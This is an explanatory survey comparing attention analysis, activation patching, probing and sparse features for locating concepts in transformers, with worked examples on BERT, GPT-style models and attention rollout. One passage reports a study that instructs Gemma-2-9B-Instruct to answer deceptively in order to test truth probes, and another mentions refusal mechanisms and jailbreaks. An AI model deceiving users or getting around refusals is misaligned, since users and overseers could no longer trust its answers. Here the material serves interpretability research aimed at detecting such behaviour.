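# Locating concepts inside transformers: attention analysis, activation patching and sparse feature extraction compared

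## What it means to locate a concept in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes text, or an image cut into pieces, as a sequence of vectors. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on transformers. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, and nobody records which ones relate to Seattle, the past tense or refusing a request. Locating a concept means finding where in the network information about it is held, and in what form.

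The word "concept" has a broad meaning here. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word for a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. "A dog" and "words of praise" both qualify, and a network may well contain concepts that people have no name for.

Researchers look for concepts in three main ways. Some read attention weights, the numbers that govern how information moves between words. Some replace activations, the values the model computes as it processes an input, and see how the output changes. Others train a second, much smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to split activations into features, each of which they hope stands for one concept. Papers tend to use the same verbs ("encodes", "represents", "stores") for all three kinds of result, although the results are evidence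 for different claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the nouns "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can also refer to different quantities from one paper to the next. Telling the claims apart first requires knowing the parts of a transformer.

### The parts of a transformer

The example used throughout is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a capable model continues with "Seattle". It comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022).

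The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every token position there is one running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds two things to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention + MLP

Here h(l) is the residual stream at one position after layer l. Since each layer only adds, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything that the attention and MLP layers have contributed so far. That is what makes it sensible to ask what a single component contributed. (The formula leaves out a normalising step. For a fixed input, as Barez and colleagues explain, this mostly rescales the contributions.)

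The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. From the residual stream at each position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The attention weight that position i gives to position j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

and the head's output at position i is the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, which a further matrix maps back into the residual stream. Models usually divide the dot products by the square root of the head's dimension before they take the exponentials. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each position i. Suppose that each word of the example is one token, and that in some head the query at "downtown" has a dot product of 2 with the key at "Needle" and of 0 with the five other keys. The weight on "Needle" is then e²/(e² + 5), or about 0.60, and every other word gets about 0.08.

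The MLP layer computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ at each position separately. W₁ maps the residual stream into a larger set of hidden units, the neurons. σ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and W₂ maps the result back. Only attention can therefore carry information from "Needle" to "downtown".

The direction in which attention can move information depends on the type of model. BERT is an encoder: each position can attend to every other position, on either side. Its developers trained it to fill in masked words and to tell whether one passage follows another. The base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, and *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studies all 144 heads. GPT is a decoder: each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the model predicts the next token from the final position in the last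 layer. In a GPT model, the vector at "Space" therefore cannot contain information from the later token "Needle", and whatever the model retrieves about the landmark's name has to reach "downtown" by the last layer. In BERT, the vector at "Needle" may already reflect the words after it. A finding about token positions in one type of model therefore cannot be applied to the other without further work.

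### Present, used and coded

Someone who announces that a model holds the city of the Space Needle "in layer 20, at the word Needle" may have any of three questions in mind:

1. Is information about the city present there? That is, can an outside observer recover it from the activation?
2. Is it used? That is, does changing it change the output?
3. In what form is it coded: in one neuron, along a direction, in a subspace of several dimensions, or across many units?

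The distinction between the presence of information and its use also appears in philosophy. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires an internal state to carry information about a thing and the system to be able to use that information. It offers decoding as a simple test of both conditions. But a system can meet the second condition without using the information, since information available to later layers may make no difference to anything they compute.

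Joshi and colleagues describe this gap using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence from a lower rung does not settle a question on a higher one. Their example is refusal. If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim an effect under the conditions tested, but they cannot yet claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism or expect the effect to survive a new kind of jailbreak. Neither result establishes what the model would have done on a particular prompt if an activation had been different, which is a counterfactual question.

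### Probing, and why decodable does not mean used

The standard test for a concept's presence is a probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines as a classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's internal activations. To probe for cities, a researcher would run the model on many landmark names, record the activation at the last token of each, and label it with the right city. They would then train a small classifier on part of this data and test it on the rest. The model's weights don't change. A linear probe does little more than take the dot product of the activation with a learned vector w.

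A probe accuracy of 88 percent means little without a baseline, because probes recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave the probe a control task with random labels, which it could solve only by memorising, and subtracted its accuracy on that task from its accuracy on the real one. The difference tended to be larger for linear probes than for nonlinear ones, which is a reason to prefer linear probes. Information may also be present despite a low score, if it is encoded in a form that the probe cannot detect.

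Even a clean score does not show that the model uses what the probe recovers. As Belinkov points out, researchers train the probe and the model separately, and nothing in the procedure tests for that use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained pre-transformer sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from the resulting sentence vectors with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 50, and did about as well on models whose training data varied in tense. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. In a companion experiment, probe accuracy was only 60 to 63 percent for models that started from random word vectors.

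Later work finds the mismatch in transformers, in both directions. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer to count black shapes. They then took the activation vector at a shape present in both a two-shape and a one-shape image, and copied it from the model's run on the first image into its run on the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although a probe could recover the count from such vectors only weakly. In the final layers, the probe's accuracy passed 90 percent, but the same swap had no effect on the answer. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by then attention has stopped carrying the count to the summary position from which the model takes its answer. The pattern held across 20 image pairs, though they tested only one model on synthetic images.

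In a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strongest causal effect was poor for decoding which of two tasks a prompt belonged to. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), it gave 54 percent accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5 percent and a probe on the whole activation reached 100 percent. When random directions do that well, the accuracy of any single direction is very little evidence of its role.

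In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) test whether the features that make up a probe also affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements deceptively, took a probe for truth, and broke its direction down into sparse autoencoder features. Some of these features ranked high both in the probe and in a gradient-based estimate of what the model's answer depends on. Removing those flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only in the probe and 1 percent for random features. On a held-out half of the data, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12 against 8.5 percent, so the features that ranked high only in the probe do affect the answers, but a high rank in the probe is a poor guide to which features matter most.

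One way to test what a probe has found is to delete it and see whether the output gets worse. For a probe direction w, this means replacing h with h − (h · w / ‖w‖²)w, which sets the reading along w to zero. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a simple example to show why this test can fail. Suppose a layer writes the same yes-or-no value y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe learns the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. The output collapses if later layers read the first coordinate and doesn't change if they read the second, but the layer still contains the information either way. The same thing occurs in trained networks. On a task of tracking bracket depth, deletion reduced a small transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, while a refitted probe still scored 100 percent.

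Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models then lost 71 and 89 percent of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3 percent when random subspaces of the same size were deleted. Most of the models' task performance therefore depended on representations that had seemed inert. In every pretrained model, the layer where a variable was easiest to read also differed from the layer where deleting it did the most damage. The question of where a variable is located may thus have two correct answers that differ by several layers. These results come mostly from small models on artificial tasks, and the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find.

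### The form of the code

The simplest way to represent concepts would be to use one neuron for each. Whether it makes sense to look for a concept in a single neuron depends on the part of the network. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons from other directions in the layer's activation space. The residual stream has no such special axes. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with different coordinates. There, one looks for a direction, meaning a fixed vector along which the activation has a larger component when the concept is more strongly present.

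A concept may also need more than one dimension. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the important properties of a "linear" code are that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, and that a concept spread over several dimensions can satisfy both. Days of the week are a possible example. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be evidence for a continuous shape rather than seven separate directions. A linear probe for "Tuesday" would succeed in either case, so its success would not show which one the model uses.

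Then there is the question of room. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model codes more concepts than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. Take two neurons and three concepts. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, but they can stand 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of an activation with a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present. If concepts A, B and C have directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions and only A is present, at strength 1, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU sets them to zero, so the two-number activation gives the correct strengths for all three concepts. This method fails when concepts occur together. With A and B both at strength 1, the activation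 is (0.5, 0.87) and the reading for each is only 0.5. With all three at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

The arrangement therefore helps only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that they are seldom present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with small networks that had two dimensions in which to store five concepts of unequal importance. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs; at 90 percent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse concepts, the best arrangement is the triangle above.

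This makes concepts harder to locate in single neurons. The first neuron in the example takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three concepts, so it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to all of them and is not specific to any one. Intervening on one concept can also affect another. If only B is present and one deletes direction A, the activation becomes (0, 0.87) and the readout for B falls from 1 to 0.75. This effect can be far smaller in a space of many dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. It is less certain whether large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise without it, and how common it is remains in dispute.

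### What "where" can refer to

A location can be a component, such as an attention head or the MLP layer at a certain depth, a token position, a direction in activation space, or a set of weights. Weights stay fixed from one input to the next, whereas activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. Meng and colleagues combined several of these senses when they located the recall of facts in middle-depth MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. They then tried to change a fact by editing the weights of one such layer. Barez and colleagues warn that a place with a strong effect may not contain the whole mechanism, because transformers can process the same information redundantly in many components.

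Each of the three methods produces a different object for the Space Needle sentence. Attention analysis produces a table of weights for every head, with six rows and six columns if each word is one token. The row for "downtown" lists the weight the head gave each word when it updated that position. In a GPT model, each row's entries for later words are zero. The word "Seattle" doesn't appear in the table because the table records how much of each value vector the head mixed in, but not what those vectors contained.

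Replacing activations produces a map of effects, with layers along one side and token positions along the other. Meng and colleagues corrupt the name "The Space Needle" with random noise, restore one clean activation at a time, and record in the corresponding cell how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers. The values are high at the end of the subject's name in the middle layers and at the final word of the prompt in the late layers. Such a map is evidence that the model uses these activations, but each cell represents a whole vector and does not show which part of it caused the effect.

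A sparse autoencoder yields a list of active features for one activation, each with a strength. For the last token of "Needle", an invented example might be landmarks 6.1, Seattle 4.8 and tall structures 2.0. Since every feature has a direction, the list is a proposal about the form in which concepts are represented. The feature names come from whoever inspected the texts on which each feature is active. As Joshi and colleagues observe, the list shows only that a few directions out of a large set are enough to rebuild the activation approximately. Another set might do so equally well.

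## Reading attention weights head by head

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to collect about the inside of a transformer. The model already computes them, so a researcher only has to run some text through it and save them. Researchers use the pattern of the weights to infer what a head has learned, and the size of a weight to infer how much a word matters to the output. The evidence supports the first inference much better than the second.

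Clark and colleagues' analysis of BERT-base is the standard example of this method. They ran the model on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each made of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. BERT's preprocessing adds a special token at the start of the input and a separator token after each paragraph.

Some of the 144 heads have attention patterns that are easy to spot. On average, four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five do the same for the next token. A few heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their weight so widely that a single word seldom gets more than a tenth of it, and their output is roughly an average over the whole segment. Finding out whether any heads track grammar requires scoring them.

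### Heads as classifiers

In a dependency analysis, every word but one attaches to another word, its governor. In "she kicked the ball", "ball" attaches to "kicked" as its direct object, and "the" attaches to "ball" as its determiner. Clark and colleagues treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. Given a word, the head's prediction is the other word with the largest attention weight, excluding special tokens. They compared these predictions with the grammatical annotations of Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank. They tested predictions from dependent to governor and from governor to dependent.

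Many grammatically related words are a typical distance apart, so a head could score well by always attending to the next word. The baseline therefore always picks the word at a fixed offset, using the best offset for each relation.

| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
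| Passive auxiliary | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

No single attention head in BERT parses well across all grammatical relations. The best one finds the right governor for about a third of words, not much better than always choosing the next word. But some heads do far better on particular relations than any rule based on distance, even though BERT's training included no grammatical labels.

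Head 5-4 also does well at coreference, the task of linking a mention such as "she" to an earlier mention of the same person. It gives its largest weight to a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time. By comparison, picking the nearest mention is correct 27 percent of the time, picking a mention with the same main word 52 percent, and using a rule-based system with four successive filters 69 percent.

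To measure what the heads contain jointly, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on all of them at once. The probability that word i governs word j is

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σₖ (wₖαᵏᵢⱼ + uₖαᵏⱼᵢ))

where αᵏᵢⱼ is the weight that head k gives from i to j, and the probe learns only the numbers wₖ and uₖ. This finds the right governor for 61 percent of words. The figure rises to 77 percent when the importance of each head may depend on the two words in question, which the probe receives as GloVe vectors, a kind of fixed word vector. A small network that sees the word vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, reaches 58. The full probe reaches only 30 on a copy of BERT that keeps its trained embeddings but has random weights everywhere else. Most of the syntactic information in the weights must therefore come from training. As with any probe, this is evidence that the information is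 present and not that later layers use it.

### Picking the best of 144

Each accuracy in the table is the highest among 144 heads, or among 288 candidates if both directions count. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, by an amount that depends on the number of examples. With 1,000 examples of a relation, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the best of 288 equally good candidates would score four or five points above its true accuracy by luck alone. Luck cannot explain a lead of 47 points for direct objects or 43 for determiners, but it could easily explain the lead of 0.2 points for nouns that modify nouns.

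The search has another problem that more data would not solve. It starts with a list of relations drawn up by linguists and returns a head for each one, even when the relation is a poor description of what the head does. Head 4-10 scores highest for four relations: nouns modifying nouns, adjectives modifying nouns, and two kinds of auxiliary verb. For all four, the best fixed offset is the next word. The head may have a more general function, such as attending to the main word later in a phrase, and each label may describe only part of it.

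The score also leaves out every word outside the relation. A head that linked each noun to the nearest verb before it would score well on direct objects without distinguishing them from other nouns. There is some evidence that head 8-10 is selective, since words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. But the label "the direct-object head" still only identifies the relation on which a head scored best.

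Heads also specialise in models other than BERT. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation transformers with 48 encoder heads and counted a head as syntactic only if its accuracy beat the positional baseline by at least 10 percent. In an English–Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78 percent of the time, against 41 for the baseline. For adjectives, the best head was right 74 percent of the time, against 72 for the baseline, which is too small a margin to meet the threshold.

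### Large weights that move little

The most striking result in the BERT study is that over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token. The separator occurs twice in a segment of 128 tokens, so an even spread would give it about 1/64 of the attention.

Clark and colleagues found that when BERT's attention heads process a separator, they give more than 90 percent of their weight to separators. If BERT gathered a summary of each paragraph at the separator for other words to read, these heads would have to attend broadly over the paragraph. Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. A head's weights have to add up to 1, so a head that links objects to verbs must still put its weight somewhere when it updates an adverb's position, and the separator would be a harmless place for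 it.

To test this, they computed the gradient of BERT's prediction loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small, so giving the separator a little more or less weight hardly affects the output.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) shows that attention weights alone don't measure how much each position contributes to a head's output. Position j contributes αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) to the output at position i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector at j, mapped back to the residual stream. The size of this contribution is the weight times the length of f(xⱼ), so a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 10 contributes more (1) than a weight of 0.9 on a vector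 of length 0.5 (0.45).

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these products in BERT-base on the data from the earlier study. The separator's contribution was small despite its large weights, because larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. Vector lengths still vary among ordinary words, typically by about 22 percent either way, so the weight is a rough but useful guide to the size of their contributions. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weights show no such trend.

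The gradient result and the length result are not independent. The derivative of the loss with respect to αᵢⱼ is the dot product of f(xⱼ) with the gradient of the loss at the head's output, so a short f(xⱼ) is enough to make it small. Neither measurement shows what would happen if the head moved all of its weight elsewhere. A long vector may have no effect if another vector cancels it or if it points in a direction that later layers do not use.

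### Attention sinks in current models

Researchers now call a token that draws weight in this way an attention sink. In decoder models it is usually the first token, often a special one that marks the start of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that give the first token at least 0.8 of their weight on average. These made up 46 percent of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73 percent in the 70-billion model and 78 percent in the 405-billion model. Most attention tables from the largest model would therefore show little besides a dark first column.

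The no-op reading has held up well in such models. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that fires when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. In that head, the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. *SinkRouter* (2026), a study of text-only and multimodal models including Llama-3.1-8B, also reports near-zero value vectors for the first token across layers. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. It proves that on a task where the model must act only when a trigger appears, a softmax model has to place nearly all attention on the first token at some position without a trigger, in at least one layer. Attention that replaces the softmax with a ReLU does not have to do this, because its weights need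 not add up to 1.

The same paper describes a head in Llama 2-7B that shows varied attention patterns on computer code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text. The head would seem inactive to anyone who sampled only Wikipedia.

A sink that contributes little may still be necessary. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with a special token always in first place. When they removed the token at test time, the sink vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Part of that increase may have occurred because the models had never seen input without the token. But they also found that in Gemma 7B, replacing one word changes the vectors at other positions much more when the first token is missing. They argue that sinks keep information at different positions from blending together as it passes through many layers, and that larger models and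 longer texts need more of this protection.

Not every sink is a no-op. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two mechanisms in image transformers that produce the same stripe in the attention map. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. Others had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every position that attended to them, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Broadcasting resembles the summary interpretation that the BERT study rejected for the separator.

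Interventions confirmed the difference between no-op and broadcast sinks. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero changed little, but giving it an ordinary value vector, or removing the attention to it, disrupted the model's final representations. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution did affect the model. These results come from image models, and it is less clear how common broadcasting is in language models. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because heads with similarly high sink scores had opposite effects on performance when removed.

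### Removing heads

Ablating a head may show how much it matters even if its attention weights do not. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of one head at a time to zero in two trained transformers, an English–French translation model and a BERT-base model further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and removing four of those eight improved it. In BERT, any single layer could be reduced to its best head without a significant loss of accuracy.

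Removing a single head may have little effect even if the model uses it, because other heads may perform the same function. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads cumulatively, in order of a gradient-based importance score. They could remove about 20 percent of the heads in the translation model and 40 percent in BERT before performance fell sharply, so many heads that can be removed individually evidently cannot all be removed together.

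The number of heads a task needs also depends on the method for choosing them. On the same sentence task, *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) compares the gradient score with a method that learns which heads to keep. With 24 heads left, accuracy stayed above 70 percent with the learned selection but dropped below 50 percent with the gradient score.

Voita and colleagues examined how a head's importance relates to its function. They multiplied each encoder head by a gate between 0 and 1, added a penalty for open gates, and trained the encoder further until nearly every gate was fully open or shut. In the English–Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations, by 0.15 points. In a second model, trained on film subtitles, the heads that attended to neighbouring words or followed syntactic relations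 were removed last. With 17 heads left, the remaining heads still performed every function they had identified.

This pruning result is better evidence for the importance of specialised heads than any attention table. But the encoder kept training during pruning, so the surviving heads could change, and some positional heads began to track syntactic relations as well. A head may therefore have survived partly because of functions it took over in the process.

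Voita and colleagues also checked whether heads with large attention weights are more important. They measured a head's confidence as its average largest weight, leaving out the end-of-sentence token. They measured importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's top output score among the components that produced it. The two measures agreed fairly well. The one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which had low confidence and pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. In the subtitle model, this head's largest weight fell on one of the two rarest words in 83 percent of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word.

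Neither pruning study specifically tested BERT's direct-object head. Researchers have since confirmed the roles of particular heads in GPT-2 by intervening on them in a task about indirect objects, but that work belongs in the discussion of activation patching.

### Is attention an explanation?

In 2019 a related dispute began over whether attention weights explain individual predictions. If a model classifies a film review as negative and gives its largest attention weight to "waste", did that word cause the classification?

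The main experiments on both sides used LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word and update a running state. One LSTM processed the text forwards and another backwards. A single attention layer then took a weighted sum of their states, and the model made its prediction from that sum.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They ranked words by attention and by gradient on datasets that included film reviews, news articles and medical records. The average correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation) ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with a recurrent encoder, and from 0.48 to 0.84 with a much simpler encoder that processes each word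 on its own. They suspect that the recurrent states cause the low agreement, since the state at a word like "waste" in a film review may carry information from any other word in the review.

They then replaced the attention weights while holding everything else in the trained model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the prediction very little. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the prediction nearly the same, within 0.01 for classification tasks. The weights they found were often close to the maximum possible difference. In one negative review, the model had focused on "waste", and a set of weights that focused on "was" gave practically the same output. Positive diabetes diagnoses were an exception. A few strongly indicative words decide those cases, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

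In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) also altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers, but their conclusion was milder. They found that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and that gradient-based rankings often predict it better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for every text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. They also pointed out that attention was hardly needed on some of the datasets. With all attention weights equal, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset. Changing the weights can't reveal much about attention if a model does as well without it.

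Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the weights could not diverge as far from the originals as in the text-by-text search. Finally, they took the weights from each kind of model and used them as fixed weights in a simple network that processes each word without its context. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too.

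| Weights imposed on the simple network (F1) | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's own weights helped on all four datasets, and the imitator's were much worse on three, so the learned weights do contain information about which words matter for the task. This is compatible with the narrower point in *Attention is not Explanation* that a heat map is only one of the accounts of a prediction that fit the model's behaviour, and should not be presented as the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that point for some of the tasks.

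Neither side experimented on a transformer, but the worry about mixed states applies there too, since above the first layer each word's vector already contains information from other words. Attention rollout is an attempt to correct for that. A single head in a transformer is probably an even weaker guide to the answer than an LSTM's only attention layer, because information can also travel through the other heads. Clark and colleagues avoided the dispute by claiming less. They wanted to know what BERT had learned, and a head that tracks a syntactic relation is evidence of that even if the model doesn't always use it for a given task.

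### Retrieval heads

Researchers studying current decoder models still name heads by what they attend to, but tie the names more closely to the model's output. The best-known example is the retrieval head, which *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced. To find these heads, researchers hide a short passage, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and ask the model a question that the needle answers. As the model writes its answer, a head gets a point whenever its largest weight falls on a token inside the needle and the model is writing that same token. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens for which this happens, and heads above a chosen threshold count as retrieval heads.

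Retrieval heads typically make up less than 5 percent of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). Models that developers derive from a shared base, for instance by training it further for chat or longer texts, keep the same retrieval heads. The method in *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) keeps the whole text in memory only for retrieval heads and lets the other heads discard distant tokens.

The definition covers only literal copying, so it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. The paper instead proposes selecting heads by how much they attend from the question to the relevant context in realistic tasks, which can yield a different set of heads.

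The score also averages over many tokens. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the definition one token at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads met it at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. The sets for consecutive tokens had an average overlap of only 0.28, where 1 means identical. In Qwen3-8B, 415 of 1,152 heads met the definition at least once.

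They then ran an ablation. At each step they ran the model once, noted which heads pointed at the right token, switched those heads off and ran the step again. This damaged retrieval far more than switching off a similar number of heads taken from the fixed list or chosen at random. Some advantage is expected, because they picked the heads for each token after seeing where those heads pointed. Unlike the retrieval score alone, though, the result is causal evidence that heads with this attention pattern contribute to copying.

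A further experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that heads can have the expected attention pattern without performing the expected function. As they switched off more of the active heads, others began to meet the definition, including several from the usual top 20. These replacements attended to the right words, but the model's accuracy in reproducing the passage still fell from 100 percent to zero by the time 20 heads were off.

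Retrieval heads may also be unusual in having such a clear function. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examines all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B over 102,400 query positions. It excludes attention to sinks and sorts the rest into operations such as reading the last few tokens, finding an earlier occurrence of the current word, or matching a bracket. For the median head, the best-fitting operation accounts for less than a quarter of this remaining attention, so naming the head after that operation would leave most of that attention undescribed.

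## Attention rollout and attention flow

An attention weight connects two positions in neighbouring layers, but the vector at each position takes in information from other words as it passes through the layers. A head in a higher layer that attends to "Needle" may therefore be collecting information that came from "Space". *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) uses gradients to measure this mixing in BERT. After one layer, the original token accounts for a median of 30.6 percent of the vector at its own position, although it usually remains the largest single contributor.

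*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout and attention flow, two ways of tracing attention back to the input. Both need only the saved attention weights.

### Rollout

Rollout starts by averaging each layer's weights over all its heads. This leaves one matrix W per layer, in which row i lists the weights that position i gives to every position. The next step accounts for the residual stream. A layer adds its attention output to what is already there, so if one ignores the value vectors' own transformation, the new vectors are V + WV = (I + W)V, where V holds the old vectors and I is the identity matrix. Each row of I + W adds up to 2, and halving it gives

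A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout treats each entry of A as the share of a position's information that comes from a given position one layer below. Shares multiply along a path, and an input token's total share is the sum over all paths that lead to it. Multiplying the matrices computes this sum:

rollout = A(L) · … · A(2) · A(1)

Row i of the product gives position i's score for every input token, and the scores in a row add up to 1.

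Suppose that a two-layer encoder reads only the tokens "Space" and "Needle", in that order.

| | W | A |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | [0.8, 0.2; 0.6, 0.4] | [0.9, 0.1; 0.3, 0.7] |
| Layer 2 | [0.5, 0.5; 0.1, 0.9] | [0.75, 0.25; 0.05, 0.95] |

In layer 2, "Needle" gives "Space" a raw weight of only 0.1, but its rollout score for "Space" is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33. Most of that score, 0.285, comes indirectly, through information that the "Needle" position took in from "Space" in layer 1 and mostly kept in layer 2.

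The score depends heavily on the even split between attention and the residual stream. Leaving out the residual term would raise it to 0.62, and giving attention a share of one fifth would lower it to 0.14. The even split comes from adding I to W and rescaling, not from measuring the model.

### Flow

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each entry of A as the capacity of a pipe. The score for an input token is the largest amount that can flow to it from a position at the top, provided that no pipe exceeds its capacity and everything that enters an intermediate position also leaves it. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the flow from "Needle" to "Space" is min(0.05, 0.9) + min(0.95, 0.3) = 0.35. The flow from "Needle" to its own input token is 0.05 + 0.7 = 0.75. The two scores are not shares of a total. They add up to 1.10 because each is calculated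 separately, with the full capacity of every pipe available. In deeper networks several paths may need the same pipe, so calculating the score takes a maximum-flow algorithm.

That makes flow much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give the running time as dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for flow, with d layers and n tokens. For 12 layers and 128 tokens, rollout takes about 200,000 steps and flow about 39 billion, ignoring constant factors.

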